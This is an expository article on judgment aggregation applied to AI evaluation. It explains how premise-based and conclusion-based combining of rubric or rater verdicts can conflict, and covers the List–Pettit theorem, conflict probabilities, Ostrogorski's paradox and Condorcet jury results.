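# Premise-based and conclusion-based aggregation of decomposed evaluations in AI oversight

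## Judging an AI output in parts and combining the verdicts

People who evaluate the work of AI systems often do it in parts. To judge a piece of medical advice, for example, they might ask whether the facts are right and whether the advice leaves the decision to the patient, then combine the answers into one verdict. A *rater* is any person or AI model that gives such verdicts. The narrower questions are *sub-questions*, or premises, and the judgment on the output as a whole is the *overall verdict*, or conclusion. A *connecting rule* determines which overall verdict follows from any given set of answers. It might require a yes on every sub-question, or it might add up points.

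A group of raters can combine its judgments in two natural ways. It can settle each sub-question by majority and derive the overall verdict from the results, or each rater can form an overall verdict alone and the group can count only those verdicts. The two methods can give opposite results even when every rater reasons without error and nobody changes their mind. Judgment aggregation studies such cases. It is a branch of social choice theory, the general study of how groups turn individual opinions into collective decisions. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, describes its task as finding collective answers to a set of yes-or-no questions when the answers to some of them constrain the answers to others.

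### Why overseers split evaluations

An AI output is often too much for one person to judge as a whole. For example, an AI agent might receive some data sources and an open-ended question and return a finished analysis. No program can check everything that matters about that analysis, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that even an expert would find it very difficult to judge directly. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), human supervision also scales badly when agents work too quickly for people to keep up, or in fields their supervisors do not know well. Research on how people can supervise AI work that they cannot fully judge unaided is called *scalable oversight*, and much of it relies on splitting hard evaluations into easier ones.

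Splitting an evaluation into parts can help even when one person could judge the whole output. A developer can learn little from a single score about why a model succeeded or failed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the single-number reward signals used in earlier model training. Separate questions can also go to different people, so that a pharmacist checks the doses in a medical answer and someone else checks the tone.

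The parts of an evaluation may not cover the question it was meant to answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which assigning subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. No method of combining the verdicts can fix this, because the information is lost before they are combined.

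### Rubrics, amplification and debate

Overseers split evaluations in several settings, which differ mostly in who or what does the recombining. The most common one is the *rubric*, a list of criteria, often weighted, for judging an output. The idea comes from educational assessment, and Chen and colleagues sort the AI versions by how finely they cut. A holistic rubric asks for one overall score, an analytic rubric for separate scores on several dimensions, and an atomic rubric reduces quality to items so small that each takes a yes or a no. For atomic items the arithmetic is short. In the set-up that *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes, an AI model receives the user's prompt, the response and one criterion at a time, and returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. With K criteria, the response's score is

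score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

where v₁ is the verdict on the first criterion, w₁ is its weight, and so on; no weight is negative and together they sum to 1. Existing systems typically set every weight to 1/K. A response that meets three criteria out of four then scores 0.75 whichever one it misses, so success on one criterion makes up for failure on another, an effect known as *compensation*. Rubrics have spread well beyond the grading of finished models: *PReMISE* (2026) notes that they anchor leading benchmarks, guide AI judges and increasingly serve as training signals.

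In *iterated amplification*, a person does the recombining. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks too complicated for a human to evaluate directly. A person with access to an AI model splits a hard question into easier sub-questions, has the model answer them, and combines the answers. To decide whether a lease is fair to the tenant, for instance, the person might ask the model what the lease says about repairs and what similar flats cost, and then draw the conclusion. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for this procedure with a model M. M is then trained to imitate Amp(M), and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The non-profit Ought worked on the broader idea of breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. According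 to Ought's *Factored Cognition*, this makes it easier for people to supervise the steps of the reasoning instead of seeing only the final result.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The debaters take turns, and the judge decides whether the transcript supports the proposed answer (*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, 2026). This process splits the evaluation into parts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes debaters who reduce a difficult question, step by step, to disagreements that a limited judge can resolve. For example, a disagreement over whether a forecast is sound might narrow to whether one column of figures is correct. The judge rules on the column, and the rules of the debate determine what that ruling implies for the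 forecast. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

### Three raters and one piece of advice

Suppose a user asks an AI system whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, and three raters review the advice. They must judge the advice acceptable if and only if it is accurate (p) and respects the user's autonomy (q). Rater A answers yes to both. Rater B thinks the advice is accurate but pushes the user towards one choice. Rater C thinks it leaves the choice open but notices a cost figure that looks wrong.

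| | Accurate (p)? | Respects autonomy (q)? | Acceptable (p and q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) |

Under the *premise-based procedure*, the raters vote on each sub-question, and the connecting rule turns the majority answers into the overall verdict. Here both p and q pass, so the advice is acceptable. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the raters vote only on the overall verdict, and the advice fails by two votes to one. List (2006) defines both procedures this way in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* and notes that a group using the conclusion-based procedure makes no collective judgment on the premises. The raters' views on accuracy and autonomy affect the result only through their individual verdicts.

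If the group votes only on the overall verdict and rejects the advice, it can't tell the developer what to fix, because it never took a position on either sub-question. Counting the raters' views on each sub-question afterwards would suggest that nothing needs fixing, since two of the three were happy with the accuracy and two with the treatment of autonomy. The premise-based procedure avoids this problem because the group has endorsed the reasons for the verdict, but it approves advice that most of the raters would have rejected if asked directly.

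None of the three made a logical error. A and B form the majority for accuracy, A and C form the majority for autonomy, and only A belongs to both. A better voting rule would not fix this, since List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can meet a short list of reasonable demands all at once.

The conclusion-based procedure also requires raters who can judge the whole output. If a pharmacist answers only the question about doses and an ethicist answers only the question about autonomy, neither has an overall verdict to count. Overseers who split a task because no single person can judge all of it have therefore often already committed to premise-based aggregation, perhaps without noticing that they had a choice.

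### From courts to groups in general

The problem emerged from the study of appeal courts, where several judges decide a case together. The American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described three judges deciding a contract dispute, in which the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. In the version in *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004), one judge finds both a valid contract and a breach, another finds a valid contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no valid contract. The defendant is liable if the court votes on each issue separately, but not if it votes on the case as a whole. The table above has the same pattern, with "accurate" in place of "contract" and "respects autonomy" in place of "breach".

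Kornhauser and Sager called this the *doctrinal paradox*, after the legal doctrine that ties the issues to the outcome. *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* (Mongin, 2012) dates the paradox's first appearance to a 1992 article by Kornhauser and its central role to his joint article with Sager the next year. Mongin also explains why neither way of voting is obviously wrong: voting on the case fully respects what each judge would have decided alone, while voting on the issues guarantees that the court's decision rests on reasons of the kind the law recognises. The joint article, *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993), favours neither method in general. It proposes that a court facing the paradox should discuss it openly and hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after weighing factors such as the seriousness of the outcome and whether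 the issues are independent of one another.

The philosopher Pettit extended the problem beyond the courts. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit, 2001), the employees of a worker-owned company decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the measure would work, and their votes fall into the same pattern as the judges' votes. Pettit renamed the problem the *discursive dilemma*. It can arise in any group that judges on the basis of reasons, even without a legal doctrine. Strictly speaking, it is a choice between two options that each have a drawback, not a paradox. Going by the premises can impose a decision that most members individually reject, while going by the conclusions can leave the group with a decision that contradicts its own majority views on the reasons.

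Pettit's general form also shows that the problem is not limited to three people and two questions. It can arise when a conclusion depends on several separable premises, and every member judges each premise and draws the conclusion that follows. Each premise must have majority support, but from different majorities, so that only a minority accepts all the premises. Longer lists of criteria create more opportunities for this. If five raters use a rubric of five criteria, all of which an output must meet, and each rater objects to a different one, every criterion passes by four votes to one, but all five raters reject the output.

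The pattern reverses when any one premise is enough to establish the conclusion. Suppose reviewers must block an output if it reveals private data or gives dangerous instructions. One reviewer sees only the privacy problem, another sees only the danger, and a third sees neither. Each charge fails two to one, so the premise-based procedure lets the output through, although two of the three reviewers would have blocked it.

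### What there is to pool

"Aggregating judgments" in AI evaluation can refer to several operations, and the discursive dilemma requires a particular combination of them. Sometimes several raters answer one question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests groups of three to seven judges on the same debate, some of them deliberating together and others voting independently. Such a group can be wrong, but it can't contradict itself because it gives only one yes-or-no answer.

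In other cases one rater applies several criteria, as when an AI model works through a rubric item by item and a formula adds up the results. Even with one rater, the criteria can conflict. If each criterion produces a ranking of the outputs, these rankings play the role of voters' rankings in an election. This raises the problem described by Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result about voting.

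The dilemma arises when an evaluation pools raters and criteria at once. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models conduct legal consultations, does both. Three judges each decide many small items, such as whether a model asked a necessary question or stated a fact correctly. Each judge's score on a metric is a rate over those items, and the final score is the median of the three. To check how much the choice of the median mattered, *DLawBench* compares it with the mean over 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two dimensions that call for the most professional judgment, using the mean would have moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

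The order of the steps can matter as much as the formula. If each yes counts as one point, rater A scores the advice at 100% and raters B and C each score it at 50%, so the median is 50%. But if majority votes on the two items come first, both items pass and the score is 100%. Plain averages give 67% whether taken over raters or items first, provided every rater answers every item. This is because averaging keeps the minority's answers at each step. A majority vote discards them, so the next step treats a two-to-one decision on accuracy the same as a unanimous one.

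### When an evaluation depends on values

A rater can look up the answers to some of these questions. Kornhauser and Sager's distinction between preferences and judgments is useful for sorting the others. A *preference* belongs to the person who holds it. If two of three friends choosing a restaurant want the bistro, the group should go there, and it would be odd to question anyone's reasons. A *judgment* is right or wrong by a standard independent of the person who makes it. Judgments of fact concern how things are, such as whether the planet is about to warm sharply. Judgments of value concern what a community ought to value, and justice is the clearest example. An evaluation task is *value-laden* when a sub-question or the connecting rule calls for a judgment of value.

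Judging the care-home advice involves values both in the verdicts on its parts and in the rule that combines them. Whether the cost figure is right is a matter of fact, but A and B may agree about every sentence in the advice and still disagree about whether a firm recommendation fails to respect the user's autonomy. The "and" in the connecting rule also reflects a value judgment, that no amount of accuracy makes up for disregarding the user's right to choose. Another developer might reasonably let accuracy make up for some of it.

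A connecting rule can require a value judgment even when every sub-question can be settled by checking. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, compare two answers to someone asking how to get to a campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other selects a single option and stays within twelve words. These are the rubric's only four criteria, and nobody disputes which answer meets which. If the two criteria about information weigh 0.35 each and the two about brevity and decisiveness weigh 0.15 each, the informative answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. Pan and colleagues hold that a rubric supports a winner only if every weighting it permits favours the same answer. They use the term *silent value completion* for cases where a judge names a winner without that support and without declaring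 the trade-off behind the choice.

Raters can also disagree about the connecting rule. Courts mostly avoid this because doctrine supplies the rule, but List stresses that members of a group may disagree about the logical relations between propositions as well as about the propositions. Suppose rater B comes to think that only accuracy matters in this kind of advice, while A and C keep to the original instructions. B still finds the advice too pushy, and no one's answers to the sub-questions change, but B's overall verdict changes from no to yes. The conclusion-based procedure now accepts the advice by two votes to one. The premise-based procedure still accepts it, so the two procedures no longer conflict, even though B now disagrees with A and C about what makes advice acceptable.

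## Why majority verdicts on the parts can contradict the majority verdict on the whole

In the care-home example, different majorities of the panel support three claims: the advice is accurate, it respects the user's autonomy, and it is not acceptable. Any two of these majorities share at least one rater, but no rater belongs to all three. The panel therefore ends up with a contradictory set of views that no rater holds.

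Majority verdicts on two claims can't contradict each other unless some rater believes both claims, because any two majorities of the same panel share at least one rater. Suppose a guideline requires reviewers to block every answer that reveals private data. Reviewers who follow it can't produce a majority for "this reveals private data" alongside a majority for "do not block". With three claims, the three majorities may have no rater in common, so their verdicts can conflict even if every rater is consistent. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) shows that majority voting can produce contradictory verdicts exactly when the questions include a *minimally inconsistent* set of three or more claims, meaning claims that can't all be true although any smaller selection of them can.

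The overlap between majorities can be small. If 100 raters judge an output that must meet five criteria, and a different 11 raters object to each criterion, every criterion passes by 89 votes to 11, yet only 45 raters accept the output. To guarantee a majority for the whole, support for each of K criteria must exceed 1 − 1/(2K), which is 75% for two criteria, 90% for five and 97.5% for twenty.

### The List–Pettit theorem

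The proof that no better voting rule would solve the problem comes from List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. They consider a panel of n raters, at least two, and a list X of propositions. The list includes P ("the advice is accurate"), Q ("it respects autonomy"), P∧Q ("it does both", which here means that it is acceptable) and the negation of each, written with the sign ¬. Φᵢ stands for the set of propositions that rater i accepts. An aggregation function F takes the whole profile (Φ₁, …, Φₙ) and returns the panel's own set, Φ. List and Pettit ask F to meet these conditions:

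| Condition | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for every combination of views that logical raters could hold. | F gives a result for every (Φ₁, …, Φₙ) in which each Φᵢ is complete, consistent and deductively closed. |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which rater holds which views. | F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = F(Φσ(1), …, Φσ(n)) for every reordering σ of the raters. |
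| Systematicity | The panel's verdict on a proposition depends only on which raters accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. | There is one function f from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1} such that φ is in Φ exactly when f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1. Here δᵢ(φ) is 1 if rater i accepts φ and 0 if not. |
| Complete, consistent and deductively closed output | The panel takes one side on every proposition, never both, and accepts whatever follows from what it accepts. | For every φ in X, exactly one of φ and ¬φ is in Φ. If Φ entails a proposition in X, that proposition is in Φ. |

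No function F meets all of these conditions. With an odd number of raters, majority voting on every proposition satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity, but its output is sometimes contradictory.

Systematicity and anonymity together imply that only the number of supporters counts, so two propositions with equally many supporters must get the same verdict. Suppose a panel has an odd number n of raters, of whom one accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and another only Q. Any remaining raters come in pairs, with one of each pair accepting both propositions and the other accepting neither. Then P, Q and ¬(P∧Q) each have (n + 1)/2 supporters, so the panel must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept P∧Q, which entails P, even though it has rejected P. If the number of raters is even,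 they can split equally between P∧Q and its negation. The panel must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which violates completeness.

This argument applies equally to majority rule, a two-thirds rule, unanimity, and even a rule under which the minority wins. Giving some raters more weight does not prevent contradictions either. List reports a later theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showing that if anonymity is dropped and the other conditions are kept, the only possible procedures are dictatorships, in which the panel always adopts one fixed rater's views. An overseer who counts the pharmacist's vote double on every question therefore still risks contradictions, unless the pharmacist then outvotes everyone else combined.

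*AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that when raters' answers to two sub-questions are independent coin flips, any rule whose verdict on "P and Q" almost always matches its verdicts on P and on Q must be close to one of two unattractive kinds. One kind gives a fixed answer regardless of the raters. The other is an *oligarchy*, in which a yes requires everyone in some fixed group to agree. This result concerns how often conflicts arise across all possible profiles of answers. Real raters don't flip coins, so a particular panel may see few conflicts under ordinary majority voting.

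The same problem arises with numerical scores. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent. But the median estimates of output per worker and number of workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. If averages are used instead, the implied GDP is €3,090 billion and the average estimate of GDP is about €3,016 billion. A panel that estimates how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and the expected damage would face the same problem. Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for judgments of this kind whenever a constraint links three or more quantities.

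Averaging stays consistent when the connecting rule is a weighted sum, as in most rubrics, because the average of the raters' weighted sums equals the weighted sum of their averages. It still fails one of Dietrich and List's conditions, which requires the result to stay the same when one more rater switches to agree with it. If half the raters give a 10 and half give a 20, the average is 15, but a rater who then switches from 10 to 15 raises the average above 15.

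The List–Pettit theorem resembles Arrow's theorem about rankings, but *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) shows that neither follows straightforwardly from the other.

### Panels whose raters line up

Since the conditions can't all hold, a panel has to give one up. One option is to give up universal domain and rely on the raters' views forming a manageable pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identified such a pattern, which he calls *unidimensional alignment*. A profile is aligned if the raters can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it. The same line must work for every proposition. Here is a panel that runs from the most lenient rater to the strictest:

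| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Respects autonomy? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Acceptable? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The majority finds the advice accurate but pushy, and therefore unacceptable. Rater 3, who stands in the middle, holds the same views, because the side of the line that wins a vote always includes the middle rater. The majority therefore agrees with that rater on every proposition, and its verdicts are consistent if that rater's are. List also proves that on aligned profiles, majority voting is the only procedure that satisfies anonymity and systematicity and gives a consistent verdict on every question that isn't tied.

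The care-home panel can't line up because A, B and C would each have to stand at an end of the line, and a line has only two ends. Each would need an end since each is alone in one verdict: C alone denies that the advice is accurate, B alone denies that it respects autonomy, and A alone finds it acceptable.

A weaker condition than alignment, described in List's review as *value restriction*, also rules out contradictions. For two sub-questions, P and Q, joined by "and", it means that the panel lacks at least one of three kinds of rater: those who say yes to both, only to P, or only to Q. For example, if nobody on the panel thinks the advice is respectful but inaccurate, the majority verdicts can't conflict.

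Whether either condition holds depends on who the raters are. Raters who differ mainly in strictness may well line up. Raters who differ in what they value, with one most concerned about honesty and another about autonomy, have less reason to. An overseer who recruits people with different expertise makes them less likely to line up. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring a panel's views closer together, but they also cite research on group polarisation that casts doubt on this. An overseer usually can't know before the votes come in whether the majority verdicts will contradict each other.

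### Leaving some questions open

A panel can also allow every profile of judgments and give up completeness, taking a position only when support is strong. Let k be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set among the propositions. If the panel accepts only claims backed by more than (k − 1)/k of its raters, it never contradicts itself. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) proves this with the same overlap argument as before. Any k groups of that size must share a member, and a consistent rater can't accept every claim in an inconsistent set.

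For the care-home advice k is 3, so a claim needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which with three raters means all of them. No claim in the example gets more than two votes, so the panel reaches no finding on accuracy, autonomy or acceptability. The required share also rises with the number of criteria. When an output must meet all of K criteria, k is K + 1, so five criteria require more than five-sixths of the raters and twenty require more than 95%. In the earlier case of five raters who each object to a different criterion, the panel would unanimously reject the output but could not say whether it met or failed any one criterion, because even four votes out of five are just short of the required share.

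A high threshold can also leave gaps in a panel's verdicts. Suppose that eight of ten raters find some advice accurate, eight find that it respects autonomy, and six accept both claims. With a threshold of two-thirds, the panel endorses accuracy and autonomy but has no verdict on whether the advice is acceptable. It could fill the gap by accepting whatever follows from its other verdicts, but it would then give up systematicity, because it would derive the overall verdict while settling the other questions by vote. If it keeps systematicity and also accepts everything that follows from its verdicts, the result is an oligarchy, according to results that List reviews. For a panel of equals, this means requiring unanimity on everything.

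How bad it is to leave a question open depends on what the evaluation is for. An overseer may find it useful to know that a panel is divided, and can send the output to more senior reviewers. But a training process that needs a reward for every output can't proceed without a verdict. List and Pettit doubt that many groups could work while leaving questions open, since a group that acts only when its members largely agree would rarely get anything done.

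### Voting on some questions and deriving the rest

Most practical procedures give up systematicity, including the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures, because each puts only some of the questions to a vote. The conclusion-based procedure also gives up completeness if the panel was supposed to take a position on the sub-questions. Distance-based rules, another family of procedures, select the consistent set of verdicts closest to the raters' own.

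List considers relaxing systematicity the most compelling way out. Systematicity requires the panel's verdict on acceptability to depend only on what raters think about acceptability. Their views on accuracy and autonomy are plainly relevant too, and it is hard to see why a procedure should have to ignore them. Dietrich and List make the same point about GDP, since estimates of productivity and employment are also evidence about it. They also explain why judging each issue separately is attractive, which is that raters can otherwise sometimes gain by misreporting their views.

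A panel that uses this method must decide which questions to vote on, and the choice can change the feedback as well as the verdict. Suppose the care-home panel votes on accuracy, then on acceptability, and derives its position on autonomy. The majority finds the advice accurate but unacceptable, so the panel must conclude that the advice fails to respect autonomy, although two of the three raters think it does. If the panel votes on autonomy and acceptability instead, it must conclude that the advice is inaccurate. The panel would tell the developer to fix the tone in the first case and the cost figures in the second, based on the same three reviews.

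A panel could also let one member with special authority decide only when the majorities conflict, with the others able to appeal, as List and Pettit describe. Many review teams already have a lead who could do this. On a value-laden task, though, the lead would be using their own values to settle exactly the cases that divide the panel.

### How often the majorities conflict

Overseers could ignore these conflicts if they were very rare. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how often to expect them. The model has two sub-questions, P and Q, joined by "and". Each rater accepts both, only P, only Q, or neither. The probabilities of these four outcomes are the same for every rater, and each rater's outcome is independent of the others'. A conflict occurs when more than half the panel accepts P, more than half accepts Q,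 and less than half accepts both.

With three raters, this contradiction arises only if one accepts both P and Q, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. There are six ways to assign these views to the raters, so the probability is 6 × p(both) × p(only P) × p(only Q). If each rater is equally likely to accept both, only P, only Q or neither, that is 6 × (1/4)³, or about 9%. The table gives some of List's results for larger panels.

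| Chance of accepting both / only P / only Q / neither | 3 raters | 11 raters | 31 raters | 101 raters | 501 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20% | 11% | 32% | 50% | 71% | 98% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1% | 22% | 62% | 91% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11% | 12% | 36% | 52% | 58% | 67% |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9% | 12% | 34% | 44% | 42% | 33% |
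| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5% | 13% | 30% | 28% | 16% | 1% |

For small panels, the risk of a conflict is moderate and does not vary much, except when hardly anyone rejects both sub-questions. In large panels, tiny differences in opinion determine whether a conflict is likely, because the share of each kind of rater approaches its expected value as the panel grows. The probability of a conflict approaches 1 if the expected shares would produce one, and 0 if they clearly would not. The rows that start with 49% and 51% fall on opposite sides of the boundary between these cases. A panel with equal chances is a special case because each sub-question remains a toss-up however many raters vote. Both pass about a quarter of the time, and even then a majority for accepting both is very unlikely.

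Adding raters usually makes a vote more reliable, but here it can make the contradiction more certain. List shows when to expect this if the sub-questions have correct answers. Suppose an output is accurate and respects autonomy, and each rater has the same better-than-even chance of recognizing each of these facts, independently of the other. A rater who is right 70% of the time on each sub-question is right on both only 49% of the time, so a large panel of such raters will almost certainly approve each part and reject the whole. This happens when raters' accuracy on each sub-question is below √0.5, or about 71%. With K criteria, the threshold is the Kth root of 0.5, which is 87% for five criteria and 97% for twenty. If the output fails one of the criteria, a large panel will probably notice, and the conflict disappears. Under an "and" rule, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures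 are therefore most likely to disagree about good outputs. Under an "or" rule, such as blocking an answer that has any one of several faults, they are most likely to disagree about answers with no faults.

These thresholds apply only if there is a correct answer to find. The table depends only on how likely each combination of views is, so it applies equally to judgments of value, even if these have no correct answer.

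Both sets of results assume independence, which real raters may lack in two ways. First, a rater who likes an answer may mark it up on every criterion. This makes mixed views rarer, and List notes that it sharply reduces the risk of conflict. In the extreme case, where a rater is right about one sub-question exactly when right about the other, the procedures always agree. Second, different raters can make similar judgments. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was equivalent to about two independent votes on tests of whether one statement follows from another. The figures for large panels are probably a poor guide to such a panel, and those for three raters may be closer.

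There is little evidence from real votes. List cites a study of a 1990 referendum in California, in which voters accepted two environmental proposals and rejected a related one. Fewer than 6% of the voters sampled had supported that exact combination. Voters never voted on the combination as a whole, but they would presumably have rejected it.

### When meeting most of the criteria is enough

So far every criterion has been essential, or a single fault has been decisive. A more forgiving rule, under which an output passes if it meets most of its criteria, might seem safer, but it leads to the same conflict. Political scientists know this case as *Ostrogorski's paradox*, after Moisey Ostrogorski, a critic of party politics who wrote about it in 1902. In the original setting, voters choose the party they agree with on most issues, and the winning party can turn out to hold the minority view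 on most issues. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives a five-voter version that carries over directly to a panel of raters:

| | Accurate? | Clear? | Respects autonomy? | Meets most criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rater 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
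| Majority | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | No (2–3) |

The output passes every criterion by majority vote, but three of the five raters would fail it overall. Raters 4 and 5 each approve all three criteria, one more than a pass requires. Their extra approvals help the output pass individual criteria but don't change their overall votes. Raters 1, 2 and 3 each approve a different criterion, which helps the output pass that criterion, but they still fail it overall because one approval is too few for a pass.

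The table is also an example of Anscombe's paradox, in which most voters disagree with the majority on most issues. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) lists conditions that prevent it. One is that the winning side gets at least three-quarters of the votes on average across the issues. If more than half the voters sided with the majority on fewer than half the issues, average agreement would be below three-quarters, even if everyone else agreed with the majority on everything. Another is that any two voters differ on less than about 41% of the issues.

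However, an average majority of three-quarters does not rule out every conflict over passing and failing. In a three-voter example of Grandi's, one voter says yes only to the first issue, another says yes only to the third, and the last says yes to both, while all three say no to the second. If the voters are raters and the issues are rubric criteria, the output passes by two criteria to one, but two of the three raters would fail it because each passes it on only one criterion. The winning side has 78% of the votes on average, which is above three-quarters.

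Grandi also proves that, with an odd number of raters, majority voting is safe exactly when every constraint on the answers can be broken down into statements that link at most two questions. When the sub-questions are independent, a connecting rule meets this condition only if the overall verdict depends on at most one of them. Under any other rule, whether it is "all", "any", "most" or something more elaborate, some panel of consistent raters will produce a conflict.

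Averaging the scores doesn't remove the problem if the panel then applies a pass mark. The five raters above give 9 yeses out of a possible 15, an average of 60%, so the output clears a pass mark of 50% even though three of the five scored it at only 33%.

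## Which procedure reaches the right answer more often

The premise-based procedure was right to accept the care-home advice if the advice is accurate and respects the user's autonomy. Otherwise, the conclusion-based procedure was right to reject it. Questions of value may not have a correct answer, but for tasks that do, we can therefore work out which procedure reaches it more often.

### The jury theorem

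The starting point is a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of raters, n, judge a single yes-or-no question. Each has the same chance p of being right, which is better than even but short of certainty, and nobody's chance of being right depends on whether the others are right. Then a majority of three or more raters is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. The probability that the majority is right is

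M(p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. For three raters this comes to p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such raters the figure is 92%, and with 101 it is above 99.9%.

Some of these conditions can be loosened. Bovens and Rabinowicz note in *Democracy and Argument* that the raters need not be equally good, as long as their average chance of being right is above 50%. Raters can also influence each other, provided the influence is not overwhelming.

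### Two sub-questions joined by "and"

Bovens and Rabinowicz applied the theorem to compound questions in a short version of *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006). Their example is a university department that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. They assume that each rater has the same chance p of being right about each sub-question. This chance does not depend on how the other raters answer, how the same rater answers the other sub-question, or what the correct answers are.

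Under the premise-based procedure, the panel accepts an output when a majority says yes to each sub-question. If the output is good on both counts, both majorities have to be right, which happens with probability M(p)². Under the conclusion-based procedure, a rater has to get both sub-questions right to accept a good output, which happens with probability p², so a majority of raters accepts it with probability M(p²). Similar reasoning covers outputs with faults. The percentages below are for three raters who are each right 70% of the time on each sub-question.

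| The output is | Premise-based procedure is right | | Conclusion-based procedure is right | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on both counts | M(p)² | 61% | M(p²) | 49% |
| Good on one count | 1 − M(p)(1 − M(p)) | 83% | 1 − M(p(1 − p)) | 89% |
| Bad on both counts | 1 − (1 − M(p))² | 95% | 1 − M((1 − p)²) | 98% |

The premise-based procedure is better than the conclusion-based procedure at recognizing good outputs but worse at catching bad ones. When the panel votes on the premises, it wrongly rejects 39% of good outputs and wrongly accepts 17% of outputs with one fault. When it votes on the conclusion, those rates are 51% and 11%.

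This trade-off holds whatever numbers are chosen. Whenever a majority of raters accept both premises, each premise has a majority, so the premise-based procedure accepts everything the conclusion-based procedure accepts, plus some outputs the conclusion-based procedure rejects. With three raters, the extra acceptances all come from the care-home pattern, where one rater accepts both premises and the other two each accept a different one. The same raters produce that pattern for 13% of the outputs that are good on both counts, 6% of those with one fault and 2% of those with two.

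The pattern is therefore evidence for the output, but not strong evidence. Suppose each sub-question was equally likely to have either answer before the vote. After a two-to-one vote by these raters, there is a 70% chance that the advice is accurate and a 70% chance that it respects autonomy, but only a 49% chance that it does both, so accepting it is very slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

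### How common good outputs are, and what each mistake costs

Which procedure is right more often overall depends on how many of the outputs are good. Bovens and Rabinowicz use q for the chance that an output meets a given criterion, and assume that q is the same for both criteria and that outputs meet each criterion independently of the other. With the same three raters and q at 80%, the premise-based procedure is right about 70% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 63%. At 50%, both are right about 81% of the time. At 30%, the conclusion-based procedure is right 89% of the time and the premise-based procedure 87%. In general, the conclusion-based procedure tends to do better when the panel is small, the raters are not very competent and few outputs are good. The premise-based procedure does better in most other cases.

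List argues against adding up right answers in this way, because a useless test can score well if what it looks for is rare. In the example with q at 30%, only 9% of outputs are good on both counts, so a reviewer who rejected everything unread would be right 91% of the time and beat both procedures. Wrong approvals and wrong rejections need to be counted separately, and an overseer has to decide how bad each one is. Letting a dangerous answer reach users is usually worse than withholding a harmless one, but when a panel is choosing examples to train a model on, throwing away too many good ones may be the bigger problem.

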